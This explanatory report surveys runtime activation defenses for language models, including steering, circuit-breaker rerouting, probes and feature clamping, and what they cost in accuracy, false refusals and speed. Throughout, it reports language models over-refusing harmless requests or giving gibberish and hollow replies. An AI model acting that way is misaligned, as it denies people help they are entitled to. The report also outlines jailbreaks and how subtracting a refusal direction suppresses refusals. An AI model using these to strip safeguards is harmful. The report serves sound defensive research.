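# What runtime activation defenses cost language models in ability, helpfulness and speed

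## How hidden-state defenses work and what they can cost

A runtime activation defense guards against misuse by acting inside a language model while it answers, whereas other safeguards filter the user's message beforehand or check the finished text. It works on the model's activations, the numbers computed between input and output. Some defenses alter these numbers so that the model refuses, and others monitor them and halt the answer if they indicate misuse. Part of the appeal is that most of these defenses leave the model's weights unchanged. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) points out that retraining a model to fix one unsafe behaviour is expensive and can disturb unrelated ones. The papers that introduce runtime defenses often report almost no loss of ability, but later tests have found wrong answers, refusals of harmless questions and slower output, so how much these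 defenses harm a model's performance is disputed.

### Hidden states and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment from this token's list and those of the tokens before it, then adds the adjustment to the list. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process with the longer text. A change to a hidden state partway through the stack therefore affects every later layer and, through the chosen tokens, the rest of the answer, so intervening there can be powerful but can also easily do damage.

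Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input written to get the refused answer anyway. Many jailbreaks are reused, and in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, users pasted in exact copies of prompts that circulated online. An automatic filter flagged the response as toxic in about 16% of uses of one popular prompt, "Do Anything Now", and in 71% of uses of another.

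### The refusal direction

Many of these defenses start from the same piece of arithmetic. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, run both through the model, and record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, typically the last token before the answer begins. Average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length one:

r = (mean harmful state − mean harmless state) / length of that difference

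Computing a direction takes few prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 of each kind. Directions computed from a hundred redrawn samples this small had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one computed from almost 20,000 prompts (1 would mean an identical direction).

It is less certain what the direction captures than how stable it is. The subtraction picks up anything that separates the two sets of prompts, including topic and phrasing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, guard against this by pairing each prompt that should draw a refusal with a minimally edited version that should not, and averaging the differences within pairs. There is also more than one direction. Joad and colleagues computed eleven, for different kinds of refusal (hate speech,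 impossible requests, incomplete questions), and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

One direction seems to be enough to control safety refusals. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested two fairly small models and found that adding more directions brought little extra control. However, even five directions together did not capture refusals that came from a plain instruction to refuse everything. Anyone who has the model's weights can also use the direction r to suppress refusal, by subtracting the part of a hidden state that lies along it, h − (h·r)r.

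### Four designs

The bluntest defense is a fixed edit. At a chosen layer it replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers call this steering. The edit is the same whatever the user has typed. A variant uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the state as a few active features, and raises the features linked to refusal.

In a gated edit, a rule computed from the hidden states determines whether the push happens or how strong it is. Canesse and colleagues compare an ungated method with three gated ones. Conditional activation steering applies the refusal direction only when the prompt's hidden states match a chosen pattern, and the other two methods vary the strength from prompt to prompt.

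Rerouting belongs with these defenses because it takes effect at runtime, when a conversation produces harmful content and the answer breaks down. Developers train it into the weights beforehand, so it needs no extra computation when the model is in use. The training turns hidden states for harmful content away from their original direction. In circuit breakers, the best-known version, the new direction is at right angles to the original.

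A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, that reads the state without changing it. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Like any classifier, a probe can be wrong. The probes that Son and colleagues trained to tell unsafe requests from nearly identical harmless ones were right 82 to 86% of the time, on a set built to make the distinction hard.

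A hidden state h with three numbers is enough to show the difference. Suppose the second number rises with harmful subject matter, the third rises with the model's readiness to refuse, and the model refuses once the third passes 3. No single number in a real model has such a clear meaning. A harmless question produces h = (2, 1, 0). A jailbreak produces h = (2, 5, 2) because its subject is clearly harmful but its wording keeps the third number below 3. Let r = (0, 0, 1) and α = 4, and let both the gate and the probe act when the second number exceeds 3.

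| Defense | Harmless question, (2, 1, 0) | Jailbreak, (2, 5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0): answered | (2, 5, 2): answered |
| Fixed edit | (2, 1, 4): refused by mistake | (2, 5, 6): refused |
| Gated edit | (2, 1, 0): answered | (2, 5, 6): refused |
| Rerouting | (2, 1, 0): answered, if training left it alone | (5, −2, 0): answer breaks down |
| Probe | score 1, state unchanged: answered | score 5, state unchanged: stopped |

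The fixed edit performs badly in this example only because α is too large. With α = 2, the harmless question ends at 2 and is answered, while the jailbreak ends at 4 and is blocked. But a better jailbreak that starts at 0.5 would also be answered. The gate and the probe can make mistakes too. A novelist's question about poisons might score 3.5, and both would treat it as an attack.

In a real model, unlike in the toy example, later layers use the third number for more than refusing, so pushing it can cause arithmetic errors or garbled sentences even when the model doesn't refuse.

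### Four quantities to weigh

The first drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary tasks. Researchers usually measure this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from school mathematics to law, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MMLU mostly tests whether the model can still pick the right letter, while GSM8K requires every step to be correct, so a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error. Neither covers the open-ended writing that people often want from a chatbot, and Canesse and colleagues call MMLU a coarse check. Wang and colleagues count a steered answer as a success only if it is also coherent.

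A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the definition that several developers use, a refusal where a safe and plausible answer was possible. The boundary is not always clear, because some models refuse and then answer anyway. Some studies count this as a partial refusal, while others may not count it. A harmless question that triggers rerouting may also get gibberish, which a tool that detects only refusals can score as a reply.

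A defense can add time and computation by delaying the first word, slowing each word after it, using more memory, or requiring a second pass through the model. Adding one vector takes trivial computation compared with running a single layer, but a gate that needs its own run over the prompt adds a nontrivial amount.

Defenses can worsen the other three measures in order to lower the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering. This rate depends on which attacks are tested and on who or what judges the replies. Canesse and colleagues had people check their automatic judge of refusals on 202 replies, and it agreed with the human majority 92.6% of the time. That is good agreement, but differences of a few points may still be meaningless.

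### The tests for false refusals

Models refuse few randomly chosen everyday prompts, so researchers have built collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The oldest in regular use is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 hand-written safe questions of ten types, including double meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by minimally changing the safe ones, to catch models that answer everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 22%. The pattern suggested that the model was oversensitive to particular words.

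OKTest tests only that weakness. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled more than a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand, keeping 300 for testing.

OR-Bench is far larger, with 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues had one model write harmful requests and rewrite them into harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. About 1,000 form a hard subset that several leading models refused, and another 600 toxic prompts check whether models still refuse harmful requests. Because the filtering is automated, Cui and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that nearly 2% of the prompts that pass could still be toxic, and a model would be right to refuse those.

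*Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PHTest, a set of fluent prompts found by an automatic search for ones that open models were likely to refuse. The prompts were then labelled by hand, 2,069 as harmless and 1,191 as controversial. The distinction is useful because refusing a controversial prompt may be a developer's policy, while refusing a harmless one is a fault. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused about as much of XSTest, another refusal benchmark, as the older Claude 2.1 did, but it refused 44% of PHTest's harmless prompts, compared with 70% for Claude 2.1.

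A model's score on one of these sets is a poor guide to its score on another. *Please refuse to answer me!*, a 2026 paper on reducing false refusals, reports that one Llama 3 model refused 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, 25% of OKTest's prompts and 67% of OR-Bench's. XSTest is probably too easy by now, since Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that a larger Llama 3 model answered nearly all of its prompts properly. If a defense adds no refusals on XSTest, that is only weak evidence that it won't add them on harder sets.

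WildChat is a record of real use rather than a test. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the conversations, and gathered about a million in 68 languages between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were requests for help with writing. Researchers can run a defended model on these prompts to see how it handles ordinary requests, though the collection doesn't label which requests deserve an answer. Its users also sought out a free service that required no account, and automatic filters flagged a tenth of their messages as toxic. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end and used only the conversations from before September 2024.

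### Why the figures must come from one setting

Every design has at least one adjustable setting: α for fixed edits, a threshold for gates and probes, and the strength of training for rerouting. Changing the setting moves several of the four figures at once, often in opposite directions.

Joad and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 2 along a safety refusal direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model had mishandled half of each group. The absolute rates therefore don't reflect everyday use, but steering clearly changed them.

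| Strength α | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% |
| 30 | 97% | 59% |
| 60 | 100% | 99% |

Raising α from 10 to 30 improved protection by two points and increased false refusals by 34 points. A paper that took its safety figure from the bottom row and its helpfulness figure from the top would report a combination that no single setting produced. Values of α also do not carry over between models. For comparably heavy steering, the same researchers used 100 on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama 3.

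Other defenses face the same tension as steering. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones. An and colleagues found that many jailbreak defenses raise false refusals significantly, in some cases to three times the previous rate. Ability scores may not reflect this at all. MMLU questions seldom resemble attacks, so a gate may never activate during the exam but still activate on benign neighbours, the harmless prompts that share wording or structure with harmful ones. For that reason, Canesse and colleagues measure blocked harm, preserved neighbours and MMLU separately. Protection also trades off against speed, since a probe that runs on every token of the answer can catch harm that a single check of the prompt would miss, but requires more computation.

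Even an honest single setting depends on how it is chosen. Joad and colleagues use the smallest strength, α, that makes the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping false refusals under a chosen ceiling. Wang and colleagues, who were studying control rather than building a defense, use the layer and strength that most reliably produce coherent refusals. Their score doesn't penalize refusals of harmless questions, because they were trying to induce them. The two procedures could therefore apply the same direction in the same model at quite different strengths, with quite different side effects.

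## The case that harmful answers can be interrupted at almost no cost

The strongest claim that a defense can protect a model with little loss of ability comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024). They used rerouting to train two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so that their harmful answers would break down partway. They reported that attacks succeeded roughly 90% less often, while scores on standard tests fell by less than 1%. Until then, researchers had widely accepted that this much protection would greatly reduce a model's ability.

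### Why the form of the attack should not matter

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves the hidden states that produce harmful content intact, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal to reach them. Adversarial training, which trains the model on known attacks, tends to fail against new ones and to reduce the model's ability. Filters on the input or output add overhead, and skilled attackers can still get around them.

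Their alternative targets the model's answer. There are countless ways to word a jailbreak, but to give an attacker instructions for a weapon, the model must at some point compute the internal states that produce them. If training disrupts those states, the wording should no longer matter. Developers then need to describe only the outputs they want to prevent, which is far less work than anticipating every input. The attacker also has to keep control of the model through the whole answer, and each new token gives the defense another chance to interrupt.

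This argument holds only if harmful answers share recognizable states, regardless of the attack used, and harmless answers do not enter those states. Most of the later criticism is about the second condition.

### How rerouting is trained

The method uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set holds harmful requests and harmful answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The retain set holds material the model should handle as before: ordinary conversations, the XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, refusals of harmful requests.

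Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, and text that triggers a refusal doesn't bring out the states that the training is meant to change. The researchers therefore added harmful answers to the training data with the requests removed. This reduced average attack success across six attack conditions from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that can change. The changes are confined to LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices whose product is added to the model's existing weight matrices. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every layer up to the 20th and compared the two copies' hidden states at layers 10 and 20. For a piece of harmful text, let h be the original state and h′ the state in the changing copy. The rerouting loss, which training tries to make small, is

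rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h·h′) / (length of h × length of h′)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the two states. ReLU leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero.

| Cosine | Angle between the states | Loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.9 | Pushes the new state away from the original |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | No push |
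| −0.3 | 107° | 0 | No push |

Without ReLU, a cosine of −0.3 would score better than 0, and training would continue until the new state pointed the opposite way. A right angle is enough to remove the original direction entirely. The loss doesn't specify where the harmful state should go instead, which helps to explain why the result is often gibberish. Zou and colleagues suggest the refusal direction or the token that ends an answer as possible targets, but left this to future work. They did try random directions. On Llama 3, two such versions failed to train at all, and 9.7% of attacks succeeded against a third, compared with 2.5% for the version trained with the cosine loss.

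For text in the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two states:

retain loss = √(sum of the squared differences between h and h′)

For example, if a harmless state moves from (2, 1, 0) to (2.3, 1, 0.4), the loss is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Unlike the cosine, this loss penalizes changes in length as well as direction.

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change during training. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T. For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150, so the rerouting and retain weights were 10 and 0 at the start, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 and 5 at the end. The emphasis is on breaking the harmful states at first, and keeping the harmless ones in place gets more weight as training continues. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

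To observe the mechanism, the researchers made the models continue an answer that already began with instructions for making an illegal drug. From layer 10 onwards, Llama 3's internal states changed direction while the model was still reading that opening. When the researchers disguised the drug's name with hyphens, Mistral's states changed direction only after it had begun to write. The researchers say that models under attack commonly start a harmful answer, then produce nonsense before revealing any harmful information.

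### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, without an attack and with nine kinds of attack. They measured ability with MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers a language model grades out of 10, and with the average score on six tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, rerouted | Mistral, original | Mistral, rerouted |
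|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Open LLM average | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Refusals of WildChat requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Results from two attacks are good evidence that rerouting protects the model in a different way from refusal training, which both attacks usually get past. One attack writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model, and rerouting cut its success rate against Llama 3 from 84.9% to 3.3%. The other shifts the hidden states to suppress refusal, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. Rerouting also worked on a model that reads images and on one that calls software tools. When an attacker forced the tool-using model to begin a harmful call, the model completed the call 14% of the time, down from 82%. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use rose slightly.

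The defense's success depended more on the subject of the request than on the form of the attack. A model trained on a single category of harm resisted that category well and others less reliably, especially if the training category was narrow, such as cybercrime. The researchers also limited their claims to single exchanges, not long conversations. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later defense of the same family, cites work in which attacks on the input's numerical form got past all such defenses.

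Llama 3 lost little ability. Its largest drop on any of the six tests was 1.8 points, on a test of everyday inference, and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.1. By comparison, a version of Mistral that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, though its fine-tuning also differed in other ways.

The last row of the table, which has received less notice, counts refusals of 500 non-toxic English requests that people had sent to GPT-4. Llama 3 refused 11 of them before rerouting and 31 afterwards. Mistral's rise, from 10 to 17, is small enough to be partly chance. The counts for the rerouted models include gibberish, which the researchers detected by how improbable the text was. They acknowledge the increase and point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests. That shows that some developers tolerated more refusals, but it doesn't make the increase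 in Llama 3 any smaller. "Almost no cost" describes the ability scores fairly but understates the change in refusals.

### False refusals on harder prompts

Harmless requests that look dangerous are a harder test. The original release can't be judged fairly on XSTest, the best-known set of them, because XSTest was part of its training data. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, repeated the training without XSTest. Llama 3 then answered slightly fewer of the safe XSTest prompts than the released version. Mistral answered drastically fewer, because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defense. Removing one small set of harmless prompts from the training data exposed a serious fault, so the retain set may protect little beyond the kinds of text it contains.

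Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the fullest criticism in *X-Boundary*. They adapted circuit breaking to multi-turn attacks, which approach a harmful goal gradually over several messages, by adding harmful answers that such attacks had drawn from another model to the training data. Their figures therefore describe a retrained version, not the models that Zou and colleagues released. They also trained a version without the multi-turn data, which is closer to the original training method. The results for Llama 3 were as follows.

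| | Undefended | Rerouted, single-turn data only | Rerouted, multi-turn data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack | 58.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| MMLU | 68.30 | 68.13 | 67.66 |
| False refusals, XSTest | 6.8% | 12% | 23.6% |
| False refusals, OKTest | 9% | 16% | 27.67% |
| False refusals, OR-Bench | 8% | 14.33% | 36% |
| False refusals, PHTest | 13.67% | 26% | 52% |

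MMLU fell by less than a point while false refusals on OR-Bench more than quadrupled, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. The middle column matters for judging the original method because it shows that single-turn rerouting roughly doubled false refusals. Most of the further rise came with the multi-turn data, which also added a good deal of protection. The results were worse for Mistral, where false refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4.33% to 55% in the full version.

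Like rerouting, conventional refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Llama 3 to refuse the same multi-turn attacks, the model refused 57.33% of PHTest's harmless prompts and lost almost three points on GSM8K. Rerouting preserved the model's ability better than conventional training did.

### Why harmless questions get caught

Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to the position of the hidden states. A question about what methamphetamine does to the body shares much of its content with a request to make the drug, so the two produce similar states. The adapters act on every input, and a change that redirects the harmful state can easily redirect the harmless one too. The retain loss would counter this only if the retain set includes similar questions. When they plotted Llama 3's states in two dimensions after training, some of the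 harmless ones were mixed in with the harmful ones. Such plots distort distances, so they are suggestive at best.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, offer more direct evidence. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of 100 malicious prompts and 100 ordinary ones, and the classifiers separated the two groups well. The same classifiers put most of 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts in the malicious group.

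The model may still be able to tell the difference. The classifiers were trained only on bland and malicious prompts, so they could succeed by recognizing dangerous topics without learning to detect intent. Son and colleagues' probes could usually tell nearly identical safe and unsafe requests apart, which suggests that the model's states contain much of the information the classifiers missed. If so, better-trained classifiers should be able to use it.

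### Repairs to the training

Lu and colleagues' repair, X-Boundary, has two parts. It adds harmless questions that look dangerous, with helpful answers, to the retain set (500 of them for Llama 3). It also adds a separating loss:

separating loss = ReLU(cos(refusal state in the changing model, original state of a harmless look-alike))

The rest of the training tends to move harmful states towards refusals, so the loss keeps refusals at a right angle to the harmless look-alikes. This keeps the harmful states away from the look-alikes as well.

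On Llama 3, false refusals on OR-Bench fell from 36% to 8%, the undefended rate, and those on XSTest fell to 8.4%. ActorAttack's success rate stayed at 16.5%, so the repair did not weaken protection against that attack. But the model still refused 28.67% of harmless prompts on PHTest, twice the undefended rate. The OR-Bench result also somewhat overstates the improvement, because the added questions came from the same large collection as the test, although the researchers removed overlapping prompts. Those questions alone brought the OR-Bench rate down to 11.67%.

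The separating loss made more difference on other tests. It reduced false refusals on the hand-written XSTest from 14% to 8.4%. On Mistral, the added questions alone raised the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 11.5% to 30%, and the separating loss brought it back down to 13.5%.

Zhang and colleagues tried a different repair, pushing less on harmful examples that resemble harmless prompts the model tends to refuse. Standard rerouting pushes equally hard on every harmful example. They average the hidden states of 1,000 such harmless prompts, measure each harmful example's cosine similarity to that average, and give less weight to examples with higher similarity. For example, if a batch has two harmful examples with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the method's adjustable temperature is 0.5, their weights are about 0.23 and 0.77. The researchers also train the model to refuse after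 a harmful answer has begun, so that it has more context.

They compared their method with others on a range of attacks and on three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous: PHTest, the hard subset of OR-Bench, and FalseReject. One of the other methods, RepBend, is a variant of circuit breaking with additional loss terms. The table gives averages.

| Defense | Llama 3, attack success | Llama 3, false refusals | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, false refusals |
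|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.5% | 45.2% | 9.3% | 37.5% |
| RepBend | 5.5% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 81.1% |
| X-Boundary | 11.3% | 41.8% | 11.0% | 27.4% |
| Overlap weighting | 8.6% | 25.4% | 12.2% | 21.0% |

X-Boundary looks less impressive here than in its own paper. On Llama 3 it added few false refusals, but it also stopped few attacks. Circuit breakers added few false refusals on Llama 3 but many on Mistral, which had far weaker defenses to begin with and so had more to gain. Overlap weighting left Llama 3 refusing fewer harmless prompts than it did undefended, a remarkable result if it holds up. False refusals fell on OR-Bench and FalseReject but rose slightly on PHTest, from 11.3% to 12.3%. The 1,000 prompts used to set the weighting came from OR-Bench's main collection, so the gain on OR-Bench may not carry over to other requests.

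### Answers that are neither refusals nor help

A low refusal rate can also hide broken answers. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on Llama 3 and gave the model 1,320 harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench. Its refusal rate dropped from 66% to 17.4%, but 77.1% of its replies were gibberish, often just a word or two repeated. If no reply counted as both a refusal and gibberish, only about one prompt in 18 received a coherent answer. MT-Bench fell by just 0.18 points and MMLU by 1.6, so the usual ability tests showed little of the damage.

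The 77.1% figure shouldn't be attributed to the original release, because Wertheizer and colleagues used different training data and applied the loss to layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. The test prompts were also chosen to look dangerous, and the small change in MT-Bench suggests that ordinary conversation was mostly unaffected. Still, Kim and colleagues had already found gibberish in a retrained Mistral, and the retrained Mistral in the newer study garbled 22.1% of its replies. Garbled replies seem to be a real risk of rerouting, and their severity depends heavily on the training recipe. They also cast some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' comparison, which used a classifier to identify refusals and reported no separate count of garbled replies.

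AnchorRep, Wertheizer and colleagues' own defense, changes what the harmful states move away from. It trains the model so that its states for harmful prompts no longer relate to one another as they do in a second, frozen model. The idea is that attacks developed on one model often work on another because both organize harmful prompts in similar ways. Other training losses move harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and keep harmless states and outputs near their original values.

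Across five models, AnchorRep produced no measurable gibberish on the OR-Bench prompts, and at most 1.1% of attacks transferred from other models succeeded. False refusals on those prompts rose by 4 to 6 points on three models and fell on the other two. Llama 3 is a weak test because it already resisted about 99% of the transferred attacks without the defense. Mistral is a better test because more than a third of the transferred attacks succeeded against it without the defense. With the defense, about 1% did, and its false refusals rose from 22.1% to 26.2%. On FalseReject, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

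With the defense active, the model sometimes answers an attack with fluent nonsense, such as a description of a device that doesn't exist. Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance and count it as a successful defense. If a harmless question triggered the same behavior, the user would get a plausible but useless reply that neither a refusal count nor a gibberish detector would catch.

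None of these methods transfers automatically to a new model. Lu and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a version of Llama trained to reason at length before answering, and harmful requests still succeeded 52.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% without it. X-Boundary reduced the figure to 13.3%. The weight on AnchorRep's main loss has to be chosen separately for each model, and false refusals are sensitive to it. On Mistral, the chosen weight of 0.7 raised false refusals by 4 points, while 0.18 raised them by 76 and 1.4 by 49, although all three weights stopped nearly every transferred attack.

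## The case that fixed edits damage general ability

Rerouting includes a training loss that keeps the hidden states of harmless prompts in place, but a fixed edit has no equivalent. On the pessimistic view, the features that make a model refuse also help it recall facts and work through problems, so strengthening them on every prompt harms answers that have nothing to do with safety.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, provides the main evidence for this view. It first appeared in November 2024 and its models are small and old by now, but later papers on steering still respond to it.

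### How clamping a feature works

The main experiments used Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 32 layers and extensive safety training. O'Brien and colleagues trained a top-k sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the sixth layer. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into 24,576 feature values, keeps the 32 largest (k = 32) and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds the results to rebuild x. The researchers chose the sixth layer because the autoencoder rebuilt states far more accurately there than at the other layers they tried, but they did not check whether refusal was easiest to isolate at that layer.

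To find a refusal feature, the researchers asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They raised each of these features in turn while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them framed as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Raising feature 22373 had the largest effect, increasing refusals of the unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%.

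Clamping sets the chosen feature to a constant c, whatever the text. The system decodes the edited values and adds back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Since the decoder only adds up directions, everything cancels except the one feature:

x′ = decode(edited values) + (x − decode(original values)) = x + (c − z)d

Clamping a refusal feature to 12 adds (12 − z)d, where z is the feature's natural value and d is its direction. This is nearly a fixed push along one direction, but it varies slightly in an unhelpful way, because the prompts least connected to refusal get the hardest push. An unsafe prompt that already activates the feature at 5 gets a push of 7d, while an arithmetic question that doesn't activate it at all gets the full 12d.

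### What the clamp gained and lost

O'Brien and colleagues tested clamps of 10 and 12 and compared them with a system prompt, a standing instruction to be responsible and to refuse repeated attempts to get around the model's rules. Besides WildGuard, XSTest, MMLU and GSM8K, they used TruthfulQA and Crescendo. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Crescendo is an attack in which another model steers a conversation towards a harmful goal over up to ten turns.

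| | Undefended | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 90.65% | 96.02% | 69.50% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 40.63% | 68.36% | 18.10% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 36.40% | 45.60% | 55.20% |
| Crescendo success | 55.92% | 42.74% | 32.58% | 29.36% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 58.62% | 35.98% | 68.00% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00% | 60.11% | 53.82% | 67.20% |
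| GSM8K | 82.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% | 83.50% |

With a refusal feature clamped at 10, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose by 32 points and refusals of safe ones by 35. With the clamp at 12, the MMLU score was only 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Clamping a second refusal feature as well lowered the score to 25.97%.

The system prompt made the model refuse more than half of XSTest's safe prompts, more than either clamp did, and it stopped far fewer unsafe WildGuard prompts. Its Crescendo figure is also uncertain, because a second run with what appears to be the same prompt gave 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of automatic judging. But the prompt barely changed accuracy. Phi-3 Mini could evidently become much more cautious without getting worse at arithmetic, which counts against the strongest version of the entanglement claim.

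How much ability the model lost also depended on which attack the clamp had to stop. One kind of attack appends a computed string of characters to the request. Clamping two refusal features at only 4 cut its success from about 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by three points and GSM8K rose by two. But the researchers had computed the strings against the unsteered model, so the strings were not adapted to the clamp. In another attack, PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's replies. Clamping feature 22373 at 4 reduced PAIR's success only from 91% to 87%. Reducing it to 10% took a clamp of 12, the setting that nearly halved MMLU.

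Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern. The figures below are for the better of the two features O'Brien and colleagues tested on it. Its clamp values aren't comparable with those for Phi-3.

| Clamp | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
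| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |

Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 added two points of protection but removed most of the model's remaining arithmetic ability. False refusals rose by only four points over the same step, so a developer who tuned the clamp on refusals alone would have had little warning of the loss.

### Wrong answers, not hidden refusals

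The steered model scored lower because it answered questions incorrectly, not because its refusals were marked as mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals and found none on any of the benchmarks. One GSM8K question describes a building with 15 floors of 8 flats each, three quarters of them occupied, and asks how many are empty. The right answer is 30, but the steered model answered 270, more than twice the number of flats in the building. MMLU scores fell in every broad category, including subjects such as mathematics that give no plausible reason to refuse. Reducing false refusals would therefore not recover the lost accuracy.

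Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge. On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 picked answer C far more often than any other letter, so the clamp may have disturbed the step that turns a conclusion into a letter. At a high clamp on Llama's other refusal feature, accuracy on TruthfulQA's true-or-false statements was 0.18%, where guessing should score about 50%, which suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form. But trouble choosing a letter can't explain the drop on GSM8K, which has no lettered answers and where accuracy fell even further than on MMLU at clamp 12.

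Another experiment in the same paper offers some direct support for entanglement. The researchers multiplied feature 22373's raw value, computed before the autoencoder discards all but the 32 largest values, instead of setting the feature to a constant. If that raw value were zero on exam questions, multiplying it would change nothing. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU at 67.73%, but multiplying by 500 reduced it to 1.80%. So the encoder registers a trace of the "refusal" feature in ordinary questions, though the trace is faint, and a factor of 500 could be amplifying noise as easily as a real contribution to the answer.

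### The philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a feature with no obvious link to safety. They had found feature 216 in the same Molotov refusal, and raising it made Phi-3 talk about Western philosophy whatever the question. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the model discussed Kant's idea of a self beyond the world of appearances. It also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Benchmark accuracy also fell, in some cases more than with the refusal feature.

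If steering a philosophy feature does as much damage as steering a refusal feature, the damage can't come from something special about refusal. O'Brien and colleagues drew this conclusion and described the losses as a limitation of feature steering in general, although their abstract emphasizes entanglement more. The autoencoder's imperfect copying doesn't explain the losses either. When the researchers replaced the model's states with the autoencoder's reconstructions and steered nothing, MMLU fell by about two points and GSM8K rose by three.

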